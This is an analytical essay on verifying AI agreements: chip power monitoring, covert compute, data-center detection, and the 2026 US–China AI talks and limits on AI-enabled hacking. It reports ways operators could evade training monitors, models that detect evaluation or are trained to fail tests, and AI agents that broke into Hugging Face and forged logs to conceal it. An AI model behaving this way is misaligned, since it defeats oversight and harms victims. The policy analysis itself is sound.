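Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers of verification until much more research is done. Both reports rest mainly on analysis, so their conclusions depend on whether the verification devices work once they are built and attacked.

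### What the 2026 tests found

Inspectors have used physical emissions to tell similar objects apart. INF inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked like it from outside, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that there are no comparable methods for detecting harmful outcomes from AI systems in advance. However, researchers have begun to develop one for the narrower task of determining what a chip is doing.

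Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of training, inference (finished models answering requests), and non-AI work. A classifier distinguished the three with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They also tried four ways of disguising training. An improved classifier, tested on each disguise without having been trained on it, caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three disguises and 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. An extra rule raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98 percent.

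A monitor can't prepare for every way an operator might disguise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore tests a method that needs no examples of training. Kimpson recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU while it was idle or doing inference, and had a detector flag anything that looked different. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training. When Kimpson mixed 188 short episodes of training into declared inference, it caught all of them, typically within three seconds. But if an operator secretly trains a model while monitors make the first recording, the detector can later miss training without any sign that it has failed.

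Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, 32,000 chips would produce more than 3,600 false alarms an hour. Monitors could respond only when many chips raise alarms at the same time, since a large training run needs thousands of chips at once. Nobody has shown how well that works in a full data center. Kimpson also used a model with only 168 million weights and did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

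A power meter might also show how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from an equation for the energy a chip uses, which in simplified notation is

E = aD + bH + O

A meter records only total energy, E = aD + bH + O, where D is the number of declared operations, H is the number of hidden ones, a and b are the average energy per declared and hidden operation, and O is overhead such as idling and cooling. Even a monitor who knows D cannot be sure of H, because extra energy may come from energy-intensive declared operations or high overhead. The most energy-intensive operations measured on an Nvidia A100 used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive.

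In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100 percent because some kinds of operation run faster than others. It fell to 5.9 percent under tighter restrictions, including a right to repeat the declared work under the same conditions. The 32,000 chips in the example could do at most about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the same percentages applied to those chips, a meter alone might miss hidden work equal to almost three training runs at the threshold. With the tighter restrictions, the missed work would be no more than about a seventh of one run.

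That is a crude extrapolation from one chip, and the 116 percent is an upper limit that may not be reachable. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 percent, which would be about one whole run in the example. Power meters therefore seem useful mainly as a check on other evidence.

### Finding an undeclared run

None of these instruments helps at a data center that monitors don't know about. To find one, they need satellites, electricity records, sales documents and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, mostly because of their cooling equipment. A cooling-tower array is unusual on a building of only 2,000 square meters. Smaller sites use chillers like those on hospitals and hotels.

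The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is limited to one classifier, which found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. The sample also doesn't show what happens when a government deliberately hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could hide even a facility with 100,000 chips, though it would be difficult.

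Existing chips are another problem. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the others, leaving about a million untraced, enough for roughly 31 training runs of 32,000 chips each. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary data centers whose owners have no reason to hide them. A government that joined the agreement would still have to persuade its rival of that, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, calls a significant challenge.

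New chips are easier to control. If inspectors followed each one from the factory to a monitored site, the stock of hidden chips would stop growing and slowly become outdated. Exploits can't be limited this way, because a programmer can always write another. Scher and Thiergart would rely on tracking chips more than on searching for secret data centers.

### When the same model needs fewer chips

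The threshold is set in operations, but governments care about what the finished model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If efficiency triples every year, then two years later a developer could match the model in the example with a ninth of the operations, and would need only about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts.

Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares four. The first is 3.2-fold, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8, and is based on the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a science test. The second, based on 231 language models, is about 2.7-fold, which means the compute needed halves every 8.4 months. The third, for image recognition, is about 2.5-fold. The fourth, which includes only improvements that work at every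 scale, is about 9 percent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, though the researchers considered this method quite unreliable.

The table shows what some of these rates would mean for a run that takes 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts today.

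| Yearly efficiency gain | Chips after two years | Power after two years | Time until the run needs less than 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8,000 | 11 MW | 26 months |
| 3-fold | 3,600 | 5 MW | 16 months |
| 6-fold | 900 | 1.3 MW | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 320 | 0.5 MW | 8 months |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the progress appears only in large runs. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade may have been only about 20-fold, compared with an estimate of 22,000-fold in earlier research. This offers little reassurance about monitoring large runs, because even the run reduced to 10^25 FLOP is a billion times larger than 10^16.

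If governments left the threshold at 10^26, the 5-megawatt run would be legal and nobody would have to declare it. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would make the run illegal, but monitors would then have to find sites half the size of the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. They would also have many more buildings to examine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

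Harack and colleagues allow five years for building a verification system. At a threefold yearly gain, the same model would need about 130 chips by the end of that period. Their report assumes that algorithms may improve quickly and that monitors must cover small data centers too. The plan therefore does not depend on sites staying large, though monitors would still have to find the chips.

The most advanced models may stay visible for longer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. While that growth continues, a secret project to match the leaders will need a very large site. A compute threshold therefore works better as a warning that somebody is training one of the most powerful models of the day than as a permanent ban on a particular capability. Daley also considers training compute a workable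 warning sign only in the near term.

### Whether detection would come in time

Adequate verification tolerates small violations, but a single secret training run may be the entire violation of an AI agreement, and governments disagree about how much it would matter. Rivals could probably tolerate missing a run that put its owner a few months ahead, but if the resulting model gave a lasting advantage, even one missed run would be too many. Daley points out that the leading country would then have little reason to join at all.

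Governments also have to act before the training run ends, because the finished model is easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of ten gigabits per second can copy it in under half an hour. Inspectors who arrive the following week can seal the chips, but they can't know where the copies are.

Suppose intelligence agencies have a 50 percent chance (an invented figure) of noticing an undeclared 45-megawatt site in any year, with the chance spread evenly over time. They would have a 16 percent chance of finding it during the 90 days of training. If the site took a year to build and was just as noticeable during construction, the chance of finding it before the run ended would be 58 percent. Even with the year of construction, the agencies would need about a 76 percent chance each year to reach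 the 83 percent needed for deterrence in the earlier example.

Detecting a data center seems possible when the site is conspicuous, especially if a shipment of chips has also gone missing. It is much less plausible for a 5-megawatt site in an existing building, where there may be no construction to see. Even so, detection is more likely than for an exploit, which a programmer can write in a few weeks.

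Daley argues that a monitoring system that finds a training run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants chips to report during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and consequences that the parties agree on in advance, such as closer inspection or loss of market access. Late information would still have some value under a rule meant to reduce surprise, because a government that knows its rival has a new model can prepare for it.

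Politics can also keep states from using a right to challenge. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to demand special inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. That would help at declared sites, where instruments can record the activity, but someone would still have to find a secret site before it could be inspected.

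### Ways around the threshold

A developer could spread a training run across many small sites at a higher cost. Rahman would counter this with chip registries, whistleblower programs and inspections of suspected sites. A distributed run needs more chips in total than a run at one site, and each extra site adds people who might reveal it.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training, either by giving it further training that takes much less computing or by letting it do more calculation each time it answers a question. Daley notes that the second method can add abilities without a new training run. A government could monitor how developers use finished models too, but Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult because monitors would have to know about every running copy. They suggest keeping the weights in a secure data center and monitoring it closely. This would not work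 for open-weight models, which anyone can already download. A finished model may also need little computing to help with hacking.

A state that steals a rival's model weights gets the model without a training run, so it does not use the chips, power or time that monitors look for. Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights among the measures that governments should start on early. Stealing weights over a network is a cyber operation, and the thief may leave evidence only on the victim's computers. An agreement on training could therefore depend on security against the kind of hacking that states have been unable to limit.

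### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

The instruments that check a training run can also reveal secrets. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models, and users' text. A monitor who sees only totals could still learn how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could shift computing to military work.

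Daley argues that better monitoring may make an agreement harder to reach. Better analysis reveals more violations in the same data, but also more secrets. The inspected state has to assume that its rival will keep the data and study it later with stronger AI, so it offers less access. That leaves the rival less certain about compliance and more inclined to ask for more access. Opponents at home can then cite the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard, much as both sides argued over three or seven inspections in 1963.

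Suppose, for example, that a monitor needs six kinds of data to check a run and the inspected state is willing to provide eight, so an agreement is possible. A new AI system then lets the monitor do the same job with four kinds. If the state, worried about what else the system could infer, is now willing to provide only three, the improvement in monitoring has prevented an agreement. If the state would still provide five, an agreement is still possible and would be less intrusive than before. Daley shows that the first outcome is possible, but not that it is more likely than the second.

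Harack and colleagues, writing before Daley, were more optimistic. They think verification generally gives governments more political room because it lets them accept deals they would otherwise have to refuse. They would address the leakage problem by limiting what leaves the data center. Simple devices would record the computing, and a data center that both sides had examined would analyze the records and release only "compliant" or "not compliant". The rival would then have little to analyze, even with a stronger AI system.

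This answers much of Daley's objection, provided the devices do only what they are meant to do. Some information would still leak, since even a series of short reports can show when a laboratory is busy. States would also keep watching each other with satellites and spies, and a treaty device cannot filter what those find. Daley accepts that cryptography can limit what a particular check reveals. He doubts that anyone has shown this for a whole monitoring system under attack by a state, and the 2026 tests on single chips were not designed to show it.

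Daley proposes that American and Chinese specialists test the equipment together before their governments commit to positions. The specialists would measure what each device detects and what it leaks, and repeat the tests as AI changes. Scientists set a precedent when they spent two decades developing methods later used to monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter testing cycles, and that the testing could begin unofficially.

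## Limits on AI-enabled hacking: the US–China talks of 2026 and other proposals

The United States and China began official talks on AI in 2026. The talks cover accidents and misuse, and include no plan for the two countries to monitor each other's training runs. Trump and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue in Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The previous dialogue took place in May 2024, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called remarkable given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents. Bessent, who later led the American side, said in May that he did not think the talks would happen if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

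### What the two governments agreed

The first details of what Washington wanted came from anonymous sources, one of whom told Reuters in early September that the United States hoped to cooperate with China on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, the United States had also floated the idea that AI laboratories in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. The anonymous source also said Washington was worried that a Chinese company would build a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* (Stan, 2026) adds that Beijing reportedly wanted to use the leaders' September meeting to reopen discussion of the export controls on advanced chips.

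If laboratories policed themselves, each would watch how customers used its models and warn the others about attacks, much as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. They would see evidence that no foreign inspector could get. But like security firms, they might be unwilling to report their own government's operations.

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York for twelve hours. The United States proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. It left chip controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

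Both governments announced an agreement after Xi's visit to Washington later that week. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), establishes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and promises "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the same two steps but uses the term "AI" instead of "SI". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Neither government's account includes a limit on AI or a duty to report incidents.

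In September, Bessent said the next step was to define protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

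The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added little on hacking. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. On 20 November, Trump said the two countries could set up safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He signaled he would keep the restrictions on chip exports.

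| Measure | Who has described it | Status after Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Both governments | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Agreed, but neither text defines an incident |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent | An American expectation |
| Protocols for runaway agents and non-state attackers | Bessent | A topic for later talks |
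| Laboratories that "police themselves" | One anonymous source | Floated |
| Looser chip controls | Anonymous sources on China's aims | The United States has added restrictions |

### Why hacking skill is hard to limit separately

AI-enabled hacking is hard to limit partly because developers can't easily leave that skill out of a model. A model that can fix a flaw in a program has to understand how the program handles unexpected input, and it can use the same understanding to exploit the flaw. Developers can train a model to refuse attacks, and Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that some Chinese companies are deliberately reducing their models' hacking abilities. But refusals are a weak barrier, as the GTG-1002 hackers showed by posing as security testers.

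Defenders also need models that can find vulnerabilities. In May the US Treasury was working with the eleven largest American banks to make sure they fixed vulnerabilities before more capable models arrived. A bank that searched its software with a weaker model than attackers had would miss flaws that the attackers could find.

Monitors who count chips would not notice a model being used for hacking. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example was trained on 32,000 chips for 90 days. Its weights take up two terabytes and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 chips can hold the model, or perhaps 32 with some working space. Those 32 chips are a thousandth of the number used in training, and they draw about 45 kilowatts instead of 45 megawatts.

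Using the model in an attack also takes far less computing than training it. The model needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so an attack in which it processed 100 million tokens would take 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the computing used in the training run. A hacking unit could run the model in an ordinary server room.

The best public measurements of AI models' hacking skill come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It has them attack simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to complete, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. With the same token limit, a model released in August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average and one released in February 2026 completed 9.8. Both were general-purpose models, which supports the view that hacking skill grows with general ability. In April 2026 the institute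 reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

These simulated networks had no defenders trying to catch the intruder, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The tests therefore show that a model can find its way through a weakly defended network, but not that it could stay unnoticed for five years, as Volt Typhoon did. They also don't show how many real companies are as poorly defended as the simulated one, though an attacker who can try thousands of companies may need to find only a few.

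In July 2026 the institute estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the most capable models on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, a developer that restricts access to a new model gains about half a year before anyone can download a comparable one. At the pace RAND measured, a power company might receive one update to its control systems in that time. The estimate covers only two models and a set of test tasks, and the gap in real attacks could be larger or smaller.

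### Rules on use

The United States is reportedly interested in discussing AI-directed cyberattacks, which could lead to a pledge not to use AI to attack listed targets, such as hospitals and power grids. The victims and their security firms would look for violations. If the attackers had used a model through its developer's service, the developer would also have records.

Such a pledge would be harder to verify than a general ban on attacking the same targets, because an accuser would also have to show that an AI directed the attack. People still made a few of the decisions in the GTG-1002 campaign. A state could argue that such decisions put a person in charge, and investigators with only the victim's logs could not refute that claim. Protecting the targets from every kind of cyberattack, as the 2015 UN norm tries to do, would be simpler.

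An AI-specific rule could be useful if it banned something that ordinary hackers don't do, such as releasing agents that choose their own targets. Like a worm, a large group of agents might attack organizations in many countries, and each victim would have its own evidence. But that evidence would be less conclusive than a worm's code, because an agent can send its commands from a distant server, and the victim may never obtain the instructions that would show whether a person or the agent chose the target.

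### Rules on spread

Governments could also try to keep the most capable models away from attackers. A developer can decide who may use a model it runs, and its own government can audit those decisions. A foreign government could check very little. It could try to open an account and see whether the developer refused, but it would not learn whether the developer had secretly given the model to an intelligence service.

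Restricting access to a model fails if someone steals its weights, so several proposals would require developers to protect them. But a thorough inspection would show an inspector from a rival government where the protection was weak, and that government is one of the most likely thieves. The United States and China could instead let a firm they both trust inspect each laboratory and report only whether it met an agreed standard. Such a firm would be hard to find, especially now that China has told its companies to stop using some American security software.

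A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this in "malicious campaigns", probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless. The original model's developer can look for suspicious accounts, but only the company that trained the new model knows what data it used.

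Rules for open-weight models are the easiest of these to check. Anyone can see that a company has released a model, download it and test it. But by then others have downloaded it too, and nobody can recall the copies. To work, a rule would have to require testing before release, which means giving someone outside the company access to a product that is still a trade secret.

China's existing rules mostly apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public, and releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as a service, the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. Beijing would also have reason to be wary of a rule that bound both countries, because Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models and a limit on releasing weights would hurt them more than their American rivals.

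### Rules on development

A stricter approach would ban building models above a certain level of hacking ability. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal signed by more than 200 public figures, urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Its suggested examples included a ban on the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure.

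The Beijing scientists' red line is a capability-based limit, so a laboratory could cross it before anyone misused the model. The example in the Global Call is closer to a behavior-based limit, since a laboratory could build such an agent as long as it kept the agent under control. A state would find the behavior-based limit easier to accept because its own agencies could keep using the technology, but other states would find it harder to check because they would have to know how well the laboratory contained its agents.

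Someone also has to do the testing, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories. They would have continuing access during training, with checkpoints when a model shows certain dangerous abilities. According to Zhao, Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a continuing right to be in the laboratory. A Chinese safety framework recommends that developers test during training and warns of models that deceive evaluators, but it is guidance and gives nobody a right of access.

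Under either system, each country would test its own models and the other would have to trust the result. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could help a little. For example, British, American and Chinese testers could each run the same simulated attack on the same open-weight model and compare the scores. If one team consistently reported lower scores than the others, its certificates for secret models would deserve less trust. The comparison wouldn't expose any laboratory's secrets, since anyone can download the model.

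A model that completes a simulated attack in 10 percent of attempts has a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row, so it could pass a test by luck. More attempts would reduce that risk, but they would not help if the model behaved differently during the test. Xiaojian Li, the chief executive of the Chinese testing company Fangcun AI, told AFP that advanced AI can tell when someone is evaluating it and change its responses. A developer could also train a model to fail at the simulated attacks so that it would pass, and inspectors would need access to the training records to find out.

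Mythos Preview has already taken over a simulated network by itself, so a strict limit on hacking ability might ban models that companies and governments depend on for defense. A higher limit would leave those models in use, but governments would have to base it on estimates of what a future model could do against real defenses, which current tests do not measure.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

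In July 2026 several hundred AI agents built on models from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face. They tried to hide the breach by forging logs, according to OpenAI and outside researchers. No government or company had told them to do it.

Earlier disputes over attribution were mostly about whether investigators had found the right country. With runaway AI agents, investigators could correctly trace an attack to an American company's systems and still be wrong to conclude that any American wanted it. The UN norm on critical infrastructure covers only what a state does or knowingly supports, so if runaway agents caused a blackout abroad, their home government would probably not have violated the norm.

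It can even be unclear which country to ask. In October, researchers reported that a group of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map application. Tencent said it had found no deliberate targeting and that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models. A model's developer, the company running it and the server's owner may be in three different countries, and each may have only part of the record.

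A government could also blame its own attack on runaway agents. In the earlier invented example, a state planning an attack faced about a 40 percent chance of an agreed finding against it. If it could plausibly blame escaped agents in half of the cases that would have led to a finding, that chance would fall to 20 percent. If the state would lose 100 units by being caught, the largest gain it could be deterred from seeking would fall from about 67 units to 25.

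AI agents can leave better evidence than human hackers because they usually receive their instructions as text, which the laboratory can keep, while a person can be given a spoken order that leaves no record. An auditor who saw all of an agent's instructions might be able to establish that nobody had asked for the attack. But the laboratory holds the record and could hand over an edited copy to protect its government. Even an honest laboratory's logs may be unreliable, as the case of the agents that broke into Hugging Face shows.

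Governments could avoid the question of intent by making each state liable for damage from agents that escape its laboratories, whether or not anyone ordered the damage. A 1972 treaty on space objects applies this rule to damage on the ground. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada did not have to show that anyone had been careless, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. Under such a rule, a state would gain much less by falsely claiming that an agent had escaped. The victim would still have to show which state the agent came from, which is harder than identifying a satellite that other countries have tracked since its launch.

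### What an incident channel could settle

Suppose that AI agents escape from an American laboratory and get into a Chinese power company's network. Engineers find unfamiliar programs on the machines that control the substations and trace the programs to rented servers in Virginia. Chinese officials would know that the intrusion could cause a blackout, and they might assume it was a deliberate American attack. Through a channel between the two governments, American officials could explain that the agents had escaped from a test and that the laboratory was shutting them down. They could also tell the Chinese which servers and passwords the agents had used.

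The engineers could check part of this within hours. They could see whether the activity stopped when the Americans said it would and whether the list of servers matched their own logs. If the list also led them to intrusions they had missed, that would be the best evidence of good faith, because a government that had ordered the attack would be giving up access it wanted to keep. It would not be proof, since an attacker could give up some of its access to protect the rest.

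That kind of message would partly answer a question from the researcher Christopher LaRoche. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he called an AI hotline a possible step in the right direction but asked how either government would convince the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. A bare assurance would prove very little, because a guilty government would give it too. The two governments would therefore do better to agree in advance on what a notification must contain than to rely on a hotline alone.

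The two governments would also have to decide what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in the same article, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* explains that Bessent and He lead the talks because they already lead the trade talks. In an emergency, though, engineers at a laboratory and analysts in an intelligence service would have the evidence. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks an alert system is easily achievable but says the question is whether the two governments would use it effectively. Private companies have no role in it yet, and a government cannot warn anyone about an escape that a laboratory in its country has not noticed or reported.

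The two countries' earlier direct lines have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The 2015 accord on commercial hacking came with a hotline, but it did not settle whether China was complying. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Unless they decide which line to use for an incident involving an AI agent in a power grid, officials could lose the first hours working out whom to call.

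A channel is useful mainly for accidents that both sides want to end quickly. It would do little about a deliberate campaign such as Volt Typhoon, because the accused government would deny the campaign there as it does in public. If American officials suspected that China had used the channel to pass off a real operation as an escape, they would be less likely to believe the next honest warning.

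### Modest steps or binding limits

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue for a narrow dialogue in which technical specialists exchange good practice on shared risks such as cybersecurity threats, without negotiating anything like an arms control deal. Export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. They report that the 2024 Geneva meeting stalled because one side sent political officials and the other sent technical experts, and they recommend that each country send both.

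Such exchanges require little trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes a similar argument for the alert system, which he says only requires both sides to recognize that they share some vulnerabilities. The talks also would not displace a treaty, because none is on offer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has repeatedly refused to slow American development, and told CBS News that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States "in a deep second position".

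Critics can reply that modest steps help to keep it that way, because leaders who have announced a dialogue and a hotline can claim to be dealing with the danger while the laboratories go on as before. Harjani expects little change in the competition itself. The Global Call's deadline for enforceable red lines is the end of 2026, but on AI-enabled hacking the US and China have so far announced only a dialogue and an incident channel.

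Arms control history gives some support to both sides. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and they concluded the partial test ban within two months, so a modest step did not stop them from accepting a binding one. But the partial ban ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, which made it easier for governments to let underground testing continue. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996 and has still not entered into force.

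The strongest objection to the modest agenda may be that it leaves out open-source policy. If open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the leading American models, testing methods and access controls for the leading models help for only a limited time, and a dialogue that excludes open-source policy cannot extend that time. Adding the subject would make agreement harder, because China would probably ask for looser chip controls in return. The technical exchanges could at least help establish how dangerous the open models are. If Chinese testers found in their own simulations that a model any criminal could download could take over a Chinese bank's network, Beijing would have its own reason to restrict such releases.
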